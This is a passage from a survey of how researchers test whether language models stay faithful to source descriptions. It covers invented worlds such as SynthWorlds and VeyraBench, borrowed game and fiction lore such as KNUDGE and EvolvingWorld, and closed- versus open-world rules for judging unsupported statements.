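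A language model then invented a new name for each named thing based on its type, keeping related names consistent, as with Metrovale and its university. Names also had to avoid hints, since "Torioka" for Tokyo would still suggest Japan. Gu and colleagues moved all dates forward by 39 years, which preserves their order and the time between them and avoids the impossible lifespans that random swaps can create. They left out quantities such as populations and heights, because readers could recognise a mountain 8,848 metres high as Everest under any name.

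GPT-5-mini, a model from OpenAI, wrote the invented version first. It knew nothing about the invented counterpart of Austria, so it could not slip in a remembered fact about Vienna. It then tagged the names with their Wikidata identifiers and used the tags to produce the version with real names. The two pages on Mumbai match like this:

| Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|
| Mumbai | Crescendo |
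| in the British Raj, 1858–1947 | in Lumeria, 1897–1986 |
| twinned with Honolulu since 1970 | twinned with Jaspis since 2009 |

A program then rejected pages that named anything absent from their facts, and pages whose real version still contained an invented name. Gu and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini that the names were disguised, prompted it to identify the real subject of each invented page, and deleted every page whose subject it identified. Finally, a model listed which facts appeared in each document, so that no question would depend on a missing one.

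Two researchers checked 798 facts on 28 pages by hand. The documents conveyed 98.8% of the facts and contradicted none, so the true rate of contradictions is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. With careful checks, then, model-written documents can convey known facts about as reliably as templates.

But that check tested only whether the documents contained the facts in the store, not whether the store supported everything in the documents. The sample page on Yardley Raleth Quor, the invented counterpart of the writer Robert Silverberg, makes two unsupported additions. The store lists Myrthwood as his residence, which in Wikidata can mean a place where someone used to live, but on the page he still lives there. The store also lists two people who influenced him, and on the page he has "cited" them as influences. The program could not catch these additions because they introduce no new names.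 They do little harm in SynthWorlds, where the questions ask for names and dates, but they would matter to a tester who scored a summary of the page against the store, because the summary could lose marks for repeating them.

The conversion to real names also seems to have missed at least one name. One of the published example questions is about when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that should have been replaced with the name of a French city.

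The whole dataset cost $372 in model fees. Gu and colleagues give the number of documents in each collection as 6,290 in one place and 6,920 in another. The lower number fits their other figures better. They report that the average page has 14.6 links, or 0.23% of the possible links, which implies roughly 6,300 pages.

### The knowledge advantage gap

Because the two collections differ only in their names and dates, a difference in scores should show how much a model gains from recognizing the real ones. Gu and colleagues call this the *knowledge advantage gap*:

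KA = *P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>S</sub>

*P*<sub>R</sub> is the score on real names and *P*<sub>S</sub> is the score on invented ones. The gap between them is measured first without documents (KA<sup>base</sup>) and then with documents (KA<sup>ext</sup>). The documents reduce the gap by KA<sup>base</sup> − KA<sup>ext</sup>.

One task used the 1,200 questions described earlier, each of which combines facts from two to four documents. The table shows the gap in F1 points. In the last column, the model received ten documents, including all those it needed.

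| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

Supplying the right documents closed the gap and slightly reversed it. For GPT-5-mini, the gap fell by 23.4 points, from 21.4 to −2.0. A single search widened the gap for every model.

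The search tool was partly responsible for the gap. With one search, it found 56% of the needed documents in the real collection but only 45% in the invented one. When a model has to search, the gap therefore also reflects how well the search tool handles strange names. To test how faithfully a model uses a source, a tester should supply the source directly.

Gu and colleagues think the negative gaps arise because remembered facts distract models from the documents. If so, this is the same conflict between source and memory that the counterfactual tables were meant to reveal. But scoring may also contribute. F1 counts shared words, so a model loses points if it calls someone by a familiar name instead of the one in the document, which can happen only with real people. Separating the two explanations would require reading the wrong answers.

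The other task was navigation. For each of 1,000 pairs of pages, an agent had to get from one page to the other by following links, in at most 30 steps. It saw either the links alone or the links and the page text. The gap here is the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Links only | With page text | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 31.0 | 21.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.5 | 13.5 | 7.0 |
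| gpt-oss-20b | 15.4 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 27.9 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 27.4 | 16.9 | 10.5 |

The text removed only about a third of the gap, because knowing the real world helps an agent plan. One agent looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to pages about Brussels, though it had not yet seen any mention of Belgium. When GPT-5-mini had only links, 48% of its steps mentioned at least one name it had not yet seen, compared with 35% when it could read the pages. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share fell from 60% to 15%.

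The guess about Ghent was not unfaithful, since the agent was choosing a link, not describing a source. A positive gap shows that the model's knowledge helped with a task, but whether the model should have used that knowledge depends on the instructions. Training can also change the gap. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to search PhantomWiki worlds, which cut its gap on SynthWorlds questions from about 8 points to almost zero.

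### One world in four formats

The documents in PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds are all prose. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether giving a model the facts in a list or a table instead makes a difference. Its benchmark, VeyraBench, uses an invented world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generates the world from fixed lists and random numbers, without a language model, and anyone can reproduce it exactly.

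Eliav rendered the world in four ways:

- **Markdown**, with a heading for each item and its properties in a bulleted list.
- **Plain text**, with the same lines but no markup.
- **Prose**, with the properties in full sentences.
- **Tables**, with one row for each property.

All four formats contained the same facts, but prose took 22% more tokens than plain text, markdown 26% more and tables 37% more.

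He asked five models for single facts, such as the name of a system's star, from slices of the world with nominal lengths of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model was nearly perfect in every format. Beyond that, results differed, and the table below shows the percentage of correct answers in the clearest cases.

| Model | Nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
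|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 128,000 | 82 | 38 | 87 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256,000 | 95 | 85 | 97 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 512,000 | 67 | 87 | 67 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 256,000 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 95 |

No format was consistently best. Plain text was by far the worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, despite being the shortest, and the best for Claude Sonnet 5 at the greatest length. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so the differences for Gemini amount to three or four answers out of 60. The drop for Haiku is 29 answers, which is much harder to dismiss.

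About three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers on the longest markdown version were statements that it had insufficient information. These count as failures because the text contained the facts, but wrongly reporting a fact as missing is a different mistake from giving a false value.

Eliav also asked about facts that the world did not contain, and no model made one up in 5,760 responses. When he put a false value in the question and asked whether it was right, models rarely agreed, with a highest rate of 8.3% for any model, format and length. These are good results, but refusals make them hard to interpret at great lengths. On the questions with false values, Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at the shortest length to 90% at 128,000 tokens, and Sonnet's rose from 15% to 79% at 512,000. A model that refuses almost everything has little chance to invent a missing fact, so a perfect score on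 missing facts means more at 2,000 tokens than near a model's limit.

VeyraBench uses short answers, so it tests whether a model can find a fact, not whether the model would report it accurately in an essay. It still gives testers good reason to keep the format fixed when comparing documents of different lengths and to count refusals separately from false statements.

### When the world is in the training data

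A tester can also train a model on documents about an invented world, then ask it questions without showing it the documents. *FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for this. GPT-4o invented 100 events and expanded each into a fact sheet of people, places and other details. It then used each sheet to write documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.

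Unlike in PhantomWiki, the questions and answers were written after the documents, by GPT-4o working from the finished text. If a document departs from its fact sheet, the answer key does too. Errors in turning the facts into text therefore don't invalidate the questions, but they make the fact sheet an unreliable account of the world.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question twice, once with the relevant document and once without, to make sure the questions needed the documents. Their multiple-choice tests used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the document.

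They then trained models from the Llama and Gemma families on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose, and larger models gained more. Training on web text alone produced no such improvement, so the gain came from the fictional documents.

The models learned least from the fact sheets, even though the sheets state the facts most directly and the models had memorized most of the sheets almost perfectly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that models learn a fact better from varied wording. However, the models also saw each sheet far more often than each document, because the set of sheets was much smaller, so the experiment does not separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition.

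When a third of the events were left out of training, accuracy on questions about them rose almost as much as on questions about the events the models had seen. Most of the gain therefore cannot be confidently attributed to learning particular facts. The models may have picked up the style of GPT-4o's inventions, or the documents about different events may have had too much in common. A tester who uses this approach needs to hold out some events, and should credit the model only with the improvement beyond what it shows on those.

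When a model has learned facts only in training, it has no source to consult as it writes. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the reference world is unchanged but the view is empty. If a model has Harrowmere's record in its prompt and writes the wrong date, 821, it has misreported a date it could see. If it met the record only in training, it may never have learned the date or may have confused it with another town's, and any of these failures can produce the same wrong answer.

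The instruction "Use only the facts below" also loses its clear meaning when the facts are mixed with everything else the model has learned. This is a bigger problem when the invented world extends the real one. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) extends the real world with plausible future events up to 2035, including sports results and natural disasters, to study how well training can update a model's knowledge. Once training has worked, the invented facts are part of the model's parametric knowledge.

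## Using novels, game lore and fan encyclopaedias as the source

A tester can also use a world that other people have written. Novels, games and television series offer hundreds of connected characters, long histories and natural prose, which a tester would need years to produce. Weir, Thomas and colleagues (2022) conservatively estimated in *Ontologically Faithful Generation of Non-Player Character Dialogues* that the writing for one role-playing game, *The Outer Worlds*, cost $1.2 million. Fans often build an online encyclopaedia of such a world, with a page for each character and place and a table of basic facts beside the text.

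A world borrowed from a novel, game lore or a fan encyclopaedia, whose source was not written as an answer key, needs more checking than one a tester has generated from a list of facts.

### Checks before using a borrowed world

The most serious problem is contamination, since a model may have trained on the novel, the fan encyclopaedia and years of discussion about both. The simplest check, used in *RECON*, is to ask the model about the world without showing it the source. The tester can ask for single facts, such as where a character lives, or set the full writing task with only the characters' names. The tester can then leave any fact the model gets right out of the scoring, or change it in the source. A wrong answer doesn't prove the model never trained on the book, because a passage from the book may lead it to recall details that a bare question does not.

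Changing the names works less well for famous books. An orphan who asks for more food in a workhouse is recognizable under any name. Gu and colleagues prompted a model to identify each disguised subject, and the same precaution would be useful here.

Fan encyclopaedias also have many gaps. Peiris and de Silva (2022), in *Synthesis and Evaluation of a Domain-specific Large Data Set for Dungeons & Dragons*, extracted data from the Forgotten Realms Wiki, which covers the fantasy game's most widely used setting. The average information box has about 41 fields, of which editors have filled in 10, so a character whose box lists no spouse may still be married.

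Worlds with many writers tend to contradict themselves. On the fan pages that Weir and colleagues used, Monarch is a moon on its own page and a planet on the page about one of its towns. The Forgotten Realms data mostly follows the fifth edition of the game but keeps some material from earlier ones. A tester can choose one edition, search for properties with more than one value, and either remove the conflicts or set a rule for handling them. The source should also stop at a stated point in the story, because otherwise a model writing about an early episode may mention a death from a later one.

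In games, players can change what happens. In the lore for *The Outer Worlds*, a dispute between two factions can end in peace or war depending on what the player does, so neither outcome is a fixed fact. The same pages also include advice to players, such as which town exit to check for a certain character. A tester should remove this advice and compare a sample of pages with the game to see how often the fans made mistakes.

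Copyright limits what a tester can publish. Weir and colleagues got the dialogue files from the game's makers, with permission to release them. Testers can also use books that are out of copyright, but models have very likely trained on the famous ones.

### Conversations in *The Outer Worlds*

Weir and colleagues built a test called KNUDGE from all 45 of the game's side quests, which are optional tasks outside the main story. It contains 159 conversations between the player and other characters. The player can choose between replies, so each conversation is a tree, with 29 lines on average.

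For each conversation, the model gets about 83 facts written as sentences. About ten describe the quest, including what the player must learn by the end. The rest are background lore about people, places, groups and creatures. In one quest, Agnes Needham begs the player to find her "little boy" Tucker, who is 42 according to the lore and has run away to join a band of revolutionaries.

Dialogue is harder to check than an encyclopaedia entry. Calling Tucker a "little boy" is false, but it is faithful to Agnes, who still thinks of him that way. A checker has to compare the line with her beliefs as well as with the facts.

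Professional annotators marked a fact as supporting a line if the line would have been much less likely had the writer not had that fact. Their choices matched exactly about 52% of the time, which Weir and colleagues consider high because there were often hundreds of facts to choose from. However, only 47% of lines have any supporting fact, so some of the agreement may come from lines where there was nothing to mark.

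The facts are an imperfect answer key. In the quest summary, Tucker left "a few weeks ago", but in the game Agnes says he left "a few days ago". A strict checker would mark the professional writer's line as a contradiction.

### Avoiding contradictions by saying little

Weir and colleagues tested two models, both now long out of date. They put the facts and the conversation so far into the prompt of GPT-3, and they trained the smaller T5 on conversations from other quests. Some versions had to select relevant facts before writing. Others got only the quest facts, or none. Human raters scored lines for 100 points in the conversations, on scales from 1 to 4 where higher is better:

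| Writer | Coherence | Avoiding contradictions | Using lore | Advancing the quest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's writers | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| GPT-3, all facts | 3.88 | 3.97 | 3.25 | 3.43 |
| GPT-3, selecting facts first | 3.78 | 3.85 | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| GPT-3, quest facts only | 3.79 | 3.90 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| GPT-3, no facts | 3.65 | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| T5, all facts | 2.70 | 3.74 | 2.35 | 2.38 |
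| T5, selecting facts first | 2.52 | 3.85 | 2.17 | 2.09 |

Given all the facts, GPT-3 avoided contradictions as well as the game's writers did, but it used less of the lore. A tester who checked only for contradictions would have judged them equally good.

On the contradiction scale, 1 means a line explicitly contradicts a fact, 4 means it is consistent with all of them, and 2 and 3 are a grey area. An average of 3.97 over 100 lines puts the total three points below the maximum, which could be one explicit contradiction or three doubtful lines. But GPT-3 scored 3.69 without being given any facts, which allows for at most ten explicit contradictions. Most single lines of dialogue are unlikely to contradict the lore, even if the writer hasn't seen it.

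T5 is the clearest example. When both models selected facts first, T5 matched GPT-3's score of 3.85 on contradictions but scored only 2.17 on lore. In the Agnes conversation, one of T5's lines was "I'll do everything I can", which contradicts nothing because it contains almost no information. T5 could also take in only 1,024 tokens, fewer than the average set of facts, so the researchers had to cut some of the lore from its input.

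The lore scale has a weakness too. A line gets 4 if it naturally uses one or more facts, so a line with one fact can score as high as a line with five. In the original game, Agnes warns of two kinds of monster, marauders, toxic pools and poisonous plants in a single line. The gap between GPT-3 and the writers could therefore be larger than the 0.25-point difference suggests.

None of the scales directly measures unsupported additions. In one of GPT-3's lines, Agnes says Tucker has been acting strangely lately. This isn't in the lore, but a rater could still give the line full marks for avoiding contradictions.

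The lack of facts mattered more in longer texts. In a smaller comparison, GPT-3 wrote trees of 31 lines, and raters picked the better of two trees. The version with no facts lost all 16 comparisons on contradictions, though it had scored 3.69 on single lines. Raters also counted self-contradictions in this comparison, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

GPT-3 may have trained on fan pages about the game, which came out in 2019. But when it wrote Agnes's line without being given the facts, it invented a story in which Tucker chased a kitten into the sewers, so it doesn't seem to have memorized that quest. As a precaution, a professional designer also wrote two new quests, which supplied half of the 16 test conversations.

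### The Forgotten Realms Wiki

Peiris and de Silva released the text, links and information boxes of the Forgotten Realms Wiki as a dataset. The wiki had over 45,200 articles in September 2022, and nearly 36,000 of them had a box listing properties and values, much like Harrowmere's record. A tester could give a model the box as a short source, or the article as a longer one on the same subject. Some boxes describe real people who wrote the books and games, and these would need to be separated out.

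Peiris and de Silva trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the articles instead of having a model write from the boxes. They then had it continue a story about a bard, a wizard and a paladin who walk into a tavern. Without this training, the model's stories mentioned Northumberland and a secret society from Harry Potter. With it, the model used places and people from the Forgotten Realms, along with new names in a similar style.

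Experts still found errors in the lore. The model turned Artemis Entreri, an assassin, into a consort and the Wyrmskull Throne, a physical object, into a noble house. It was not given a source, so these are not clear cases of unfaithfulness.

For an automatic check, Peiris and de Silva trained the same model to predict the category of a name in the generated text, using the information boxes as the source of correct labels. It was right 99.3% of the time on a set of 100 examples. This score measures the classifier's accuracy rather than the story's faithfulness, because the classifier could correctly label the throne as an object even if the story treats it as a family. A better check would compare the category implied by the story with the one in the box.

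### Tables and summaries that leave out the plot

*WIKITABLET* (Chen, Wiseman and Gimpel, 2021) pairs about 1.5 million sections of Wikipedia articles with tables. One section retells a comic-book story about Wolfsbane, a superhero in the X-Men. The input for this section includes a table of general facts, such as her birth name, and a table of names from the section, including Father Craig, Muir Island and a group called the Purifiers.

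The second table has the names but not the events. In the real section, Wolfsbane learns that Father Craig was in league with the Purifiers. In one generated version, Father Craig recruits the X-Men, dies in battle and then rescues someone. A checker can object to the rescue because he is already dead, but the tables don't show whether he recruited anyone. The tables don't support almost any of the events in such a text, and a model could not write the section without making some up.

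Chen and colleagues collected the tables automatically, which introduced errors. The table for a film of *Journey to the Center of the Earth* lists 20th Century Fox as a "musical composition", so a model that repeated it faithfully would make an obvious mistake.

Human raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 5, giving the real Wikipedia text 3.8 and the model's text 3.9 with each of three generation methods. These scores don't mean that the model was as accurate as Wikipedia, because the raters compared each text only with the table of general facts, which often has little to do with the plot. Raters could also miss obvious impossibilities, as when one gave full marks for coherence to a text in which a man marries a woman more than a year before she was born.

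Chen and colleagues trained their models from scratch because existing ones had typically trained on all of Wikipedia, including the test sections. This is a good defence against contamination, but it doesn't help someone who wants to test a commercial model.

TVStoryGen gives the model much more to work from. Chen and Gimpel (2021) collected 26,000 fan-written accounts of television episodes, averaging about 1,900 tokens each. The model has to write such an account from a brief summary and the fan pages about the characters, which together average 25,900 tokens by Weir and colleagues' count. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022), a thesis, gives an example from *The Simpsons* in which the summary covers only the start of the episode, so the model has to work out the rest from what it can learn about the characters.

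Chen and Gimpel scored faithfulness with "reverse models", trained to recover the source material from a story. The source should be easier to recover from a story that conveys it well, so this method should penalize omissions. It seems less suited to catching unsupported additions, because a story could include everything in the source plus an invented murder, and the source would still be easy to recover.

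The model that did best on automatic metrics sometimes departed from the summary. It also had an "oracle" to select the relevant parts of the character pages, and someone writing a new story would not have one.

### Worlds that change between scenes

The sources described so far stay fixed while the model writes, but in *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model has to keep track of a world that changes. If a storm blows the roof off a shop in one scene, the roof should still be missing in the next unless someone has repaired it.

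Zong and colleagues chose 57 out-of-copyright books told in chronological order, including *Oliver Twist* and *Treasure Island*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through each book scene by scene and recorded general conditions such as laws and customs, the state of each location and its important objects, and a profile of each character. It used later scenes to confirm that changes were real. For example, if an idle student reflects on a failure, the model counts him as changed once a later scene shows him working hard.

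Each of the 222 tests starts from a snapshot partway through a book. The tested model then continues the story for up to 20 scenes:

1. It chooses the characters, place and situation for the next scene, and gives each character a motive.
2. It writes the scene one turn at a time and updates the record of the world after each turn.
3. It updates the profiles of the characters who took part. Weak signs of change go into a separate "hidden tracker" until there is enough evidence to alter a profile.

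The new story can depart from the book, so the tester can no longer check scenes against the book. The source description is now the snapshot plus whatever the model has recorded since. If the model records an open door as locked, a later scene with a locked door matches the record but contradicts the story. The tester therefore has to check the model's updates as well as the scenes.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the results on 20 measures from 0 to 100. The table shows three of them:

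| Model | Fidelity to character profiles | Accuracy of location records | Accuracy of general conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.5 | 41.1 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 94.7 | 64.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.8 | 70.5 | 59.9 |

Models appear to be better at staying in character than at keeping an accurate record of the world. The scores behind this comparison start at 50, and the judge adds 1 to 10 points for each merit and subtracts 1 to 10 for each fault. They are not percentages of correct facts, because a record with nothing notable about it scores 50 and a merit can cancel out a contradiction.

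If a model's output breaks the required format and ends the story early, the affected measures also fall, as if the model had scored zero on one extra scene. This penalty probably explains much of Claude Sonnet 4.6's poor result on both kinds of record. It was good at choosing characters and places, but scored 58.8 for following instructions when managing the world, against 89.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

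A model can fail to record changes without lowering its accuracy score. When Zong and colleagues removed world updates from GPT-5.3-Chat's runs, its accuracy on general conditions rose slightly, from 51.1 to 51.9. Laws and customs rarely change within a few scenes, so an old record usually stays correct. But a separate score for updating general conditions at the right times fell from 70.0 to 43.5. As in KNUDGE, a model can avoid errors by doing very little, so a second measure is needed to detect this.

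Zong and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1-Chat as judges. All three judges ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first overall at managing the world. Its lead over GPT-5.3-Chat was about five points with the Claude judge and under three with each of the others. The Claude judge may favour a model from its own family, though one comparison is not enough to show this.

Using old books solves the copyright problem but makes contamination almost certain. Zong and colleagues kept some books out of their own training data, but the models they started from had probably already trained on them. Knowing the plot helps a model less once the story departs from the original, but a model that has memorised *Oliver Twist* can still use it to stay in character. Running the same scenes without the profiles would help show how much contamination affects the results.

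Other recent role-play systems track less of the world. According to Zong and colleagues, CoSER (2025) and AdaMARP (2026) have several characters act out scenes from books but do not model the world around the characters. BookWorld (2025) updates characters' goals and a general record of events, but not their full profiles or the objects in a room. With GPT-5.3-Chat, BookWorld scored 52.2 for continuity across scenes and EvolvingWorld scored 68.4. EvolvingWorld's creators designed the measures, so the comparison may favour their system.

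EvolvingWorld still keeps only one record of the world for all its characters. Zong and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers an object being on a table when it is on a chair. If a character says the object is on the table, the record alone cannot show whether the mistake is the model's or the character's.

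## Statements the description neither confirms nor denies

Every description leaves things out. Harrowmere's record contains eight facts, none about marriages, and even a long novel omits most of its characters' birthdays. A tester needs a rule for judging statements about what is missing, and two simple ones come from database research.

Under the *closed-world rule*, anything the description doesn't state is false. People read train timetables this way. If no 9:15 train is listed, they conclude that there isn't one. Under the *open-world rule*, anything the description doesn't state is unknown. If a doctor's notes don't mention an allergy, the patient may still have one.

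The choice affects all three of these statements about Harrowmere:

| Statement | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule |
|---|---|---|
| "the widow Ysolt Venn" | contradiction | unsupported addition |
| "Harrowmere has a market" | contradiction | unsupported addition |
| "the town lies open to attack" | supported | unsupported addition |

The record lists no husband, so under the closed-world rule Ysolt Venn never had one and cannot be a widow. The claim that Harrowmere has a market is false for the same reason. But the rule also makes the opposite claims true, so if a model wrote that Harrowmere has no market, no streets and no children, a checker would have to accept it.

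The third statement is less obvious because the record rules out walls but not other defences, such as a garrison or a steep hill. Under the open-world rule, we therefore can't tell whether the town is open to attack. Under the closed-world rule, the town has no garrison or hill because the record mentions neither, so it is open to attack. The closed-world rule is thus harsher on the first two statements and more lenient on the third.

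Most sources need a mixture of closed-world and open-world rules. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had four models write statements such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about invented tables of 15 rows. A checker can test that statement only by assuming the rows are the whole population, which is a closed-world rule for rows. The rule was open-world for everything else, and a statement that brought in outside information failed a separate check called grounding. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, passed the grounding check every time, but only 48.7% of its statements were true of the table by the automatic count.

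To decide which rule fits a property, a tester can ask whether the source would have included the fact if it were true. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (Van Deemter, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane. Listeners will conclude that no hurricane is coming, because a forecaster would have mentioned one. But if an eight-row record doesn't mention a market, nobody would conclude that there isn't one.

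### Lewis on truth in fiction

The philosopher David Lewis dealt with a similar problem in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes lacks a third nostril, but a reader who imagined one would have misunderstood the stories. But Lewis thought it absurd to expect an answer about Inspector Lestrade's blood type. The open-world rule leaves both the nostril and the blood type undecided, and the closed-world rule implies that Lestrade has no blood type.

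Lewis's solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. He considers only the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and compares them with the real world:

Whether a statement is true in a story depends on the possible worlds where the story is known fact. The statement is true in the story if it holds in one of these worlds that is more like the real world than any of them where it fails.

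Holmes doesn't have a third nostril, because giving him one would make his world less like ours for no reason. But a world where Lestrade has type A blood is about as close to ours as one where he has type O, so neither statement about his blood type is true in the story.

Lewis also gave a second version, which replaces the real world with the world as the author's community generally believed it to be. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell rope. A zoologist later objected that this species cannot climb ropes. Holmes is therefore wrong under the first version but right under the second, since Conan Doyle's readers didn't know this about the snake.

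This suggests that an annotator should assume whatever ordinary readers believe about the world unless the source gives a reason not to, and should leave out specialist knowledge, as with the snake. A salt-trading town of 4,300 people would normally have a market, so "Harrowmere has a market" counts as true. The claim that its ruler is a widow does not, because some women who rule are widows and others aren't. A statement that the town has walls would still be a contradiction, because the record takes precedence over what readers would otherwise expect.

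One objection is that readers also bring expectations from other stories. Lewis himself gave the example of a dragon story that never mentions fire. The dragon probably breathes fire anyway, because dragons in such stories do, even though fire-breathing dragons don't exist and nobody believes they do. He allowed for this by letting some truths carry over from other fiction. That seems right, but it means an annotator has to know the genre. In a historical novel, Harrowmere's patron god Orrin is presumably just someone people believe in. In a fantasy game, he may be a real person who answers prayers, which would make "Orrin protects the town" a reasonable thing to write.

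Lewis's account also covers only what is true in Harrowmere, not whether the model kept to its source. The statement about the market can be true in his sense and still come entirely from the model's parametric knowledge. Such an addition does little harm in a guidebook to a fantasy world, but software that summarizes clinical notes should not add a symptom merely because most patients with the disease have it.

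### Rules that annotators have used

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, adopted something close to Lewis's second version. Her systems wrote the opening sentences of biographies from Wikipedia's tables of facts, and her raters counted a sentence as faithful if the table or "non-expert background knowledge" supported it. With such knowledge, a reader can infer that someone born in Paris is probably French and that a midfielder at Juventus is a soccer player. Because such inferences are a grey area, raters could also choose "mostly faithful" for them, and they often did.

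In the notation introduced earlier, where *R* is the source and *c* a claim, these rules all add a set of background assumptions *B* and ask whether

*R*, *B* ⊨ *c*

Under a strict open-world rule, *B* is empty. Under a closed-world rule, it contains the denial of every basic fact that *R* leaves out. Under Filippova's rule, it contains everyday knowledge. The notation does not quite fit that last case, because ⊨ allows no exceptions and everyday knowledge has many. Van Deemter asks whether an addition that is very probably true is a hallucination, but does not answer.

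*B* is also hard to write down. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) avoids the problem by using a text that a person has written from the same facts. A detail that is missing from the facts but appears in that text counts as a reasonable inference. This makes annotators more consistent, but it also makes one writer's assumptions the standard. If the writer happened to call Ysolt Venn a widow, annotators would accept "widow" as a reasonable inference. Onderková and Dušek point out in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that people may make different assumptions when they write from the same data.

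In a pilot study of commercial advertisements, van Deemter and his colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook claims like "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a customer could hardly prove them false in court. He concedes that this shifts the test from what follows from the input towards what is true in reality. That is sensible for advertisements, but an invented town has no reality to check against. A tester would still need a policy on phrases like "charming Harrowmere", and the simplest is probably to leave expressions of taste out of the count.

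Other researchers give doubtful statements their own category. In the 2026 study of weather, sports and other data mentioned earlier, Song and colleagues sorted errors into "incorrect fact", "not checkable", "misleading" and "other". "Not checkable" corresponds roughly to an unsupported addition under the open-world rule. "Misleading" is for statements that may be accurate but leave a false impression. Van Deemter also gives an example of this, in which a man boasts of his permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt.

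Three annotators applied these categories to 240 texts. Song and colleagues measured agreement with alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. It was 0.810 for incorrect facts and 0.871 for "other", but much lower and even negative for the other two categories. So people can agree on whether 821 contradicts 812 but have trouble agreeing on what a table leaves open, at least when given category names and short guidelines.

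For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, five annotators labeled each of 4,000 short texts yes or no according to whether a reference supported it. They were split on 29% to 32% of the texts. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because when the organizers reviewed 200 individual labels, they could reconstruct a sensible reason for every one. The split votes support Reiter's (2025) complaint, in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, that nearly all academic work treats hallucination as a yes-or-no matter even though real readers' needs are messier.

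### Grading inferences like evidence

*CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to make these judgements more systematic. It separates factual statements, which rephrase the source, from what it calls cognitive statements, which draw an inference from it. "Harrowmere has no town walls" is factual, and "the town lies open to attack" is cognitive. A factual statement either matches the source or doesn't. Cognitive statements are judged by three criteria adapted from how courts assess evidence, so an inference can meet a low standard and fail a higher one.

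The dataset in *CogniBench* has 2,516 labelled sentences. Only 2.6% of the models' inferences failed the "rational" criterion, meaning they made no sense, but 64.8% failed the "grounded" criterion, meaning they went further than the source could justify. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which criterion the tester uses.

Annotators who made a series of smaller decisions agreed 96.19% of the time, compared with 91.51% for those who chose a final label directly. Breaking the decision into steps therefore removed more than half of the disagreements. High agreement rates can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. For instance, two people who each rejected a random 2.6% of inferences would agree on "rational" about 95% of the time without reading anything. The improvement from one method to the other is more informative than either figure alone.

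### A scheme based on logic

Van Deemter's proposal is more formal. It uses the same "follows from" relation as before but applies it in both directions, from input to output and from output to input. Suppose the input is just two facts, that Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere and that its main trade is salt:

| Category | Output follows from input | Input follows from output | Example output |
|---|---|---|---|
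| Well matched | yes | yes | Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere, whose main trade is salt. |
| Too weak | yes | no | Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere. |
| Too strong | no | yes | The widow Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere, whose main trade is salt. |
| Independent | no | no | The widow Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere. |
| Contradictory | no | no | Ysolt Venn rules Harrowmere, whose main trade is wool. |

The last two categories differ because the input rules out the wool trade but not the widow. Older definitions merge some of these categories. Ji and colleagues' term "extrinsic hallucination" covers both "too strong" and "independent", although only the independent text also omits something. Dušek and Kasner's test detects an addition and an omission in each of the last two rows, so it cannot distinguish an unsupported detail from a false one.

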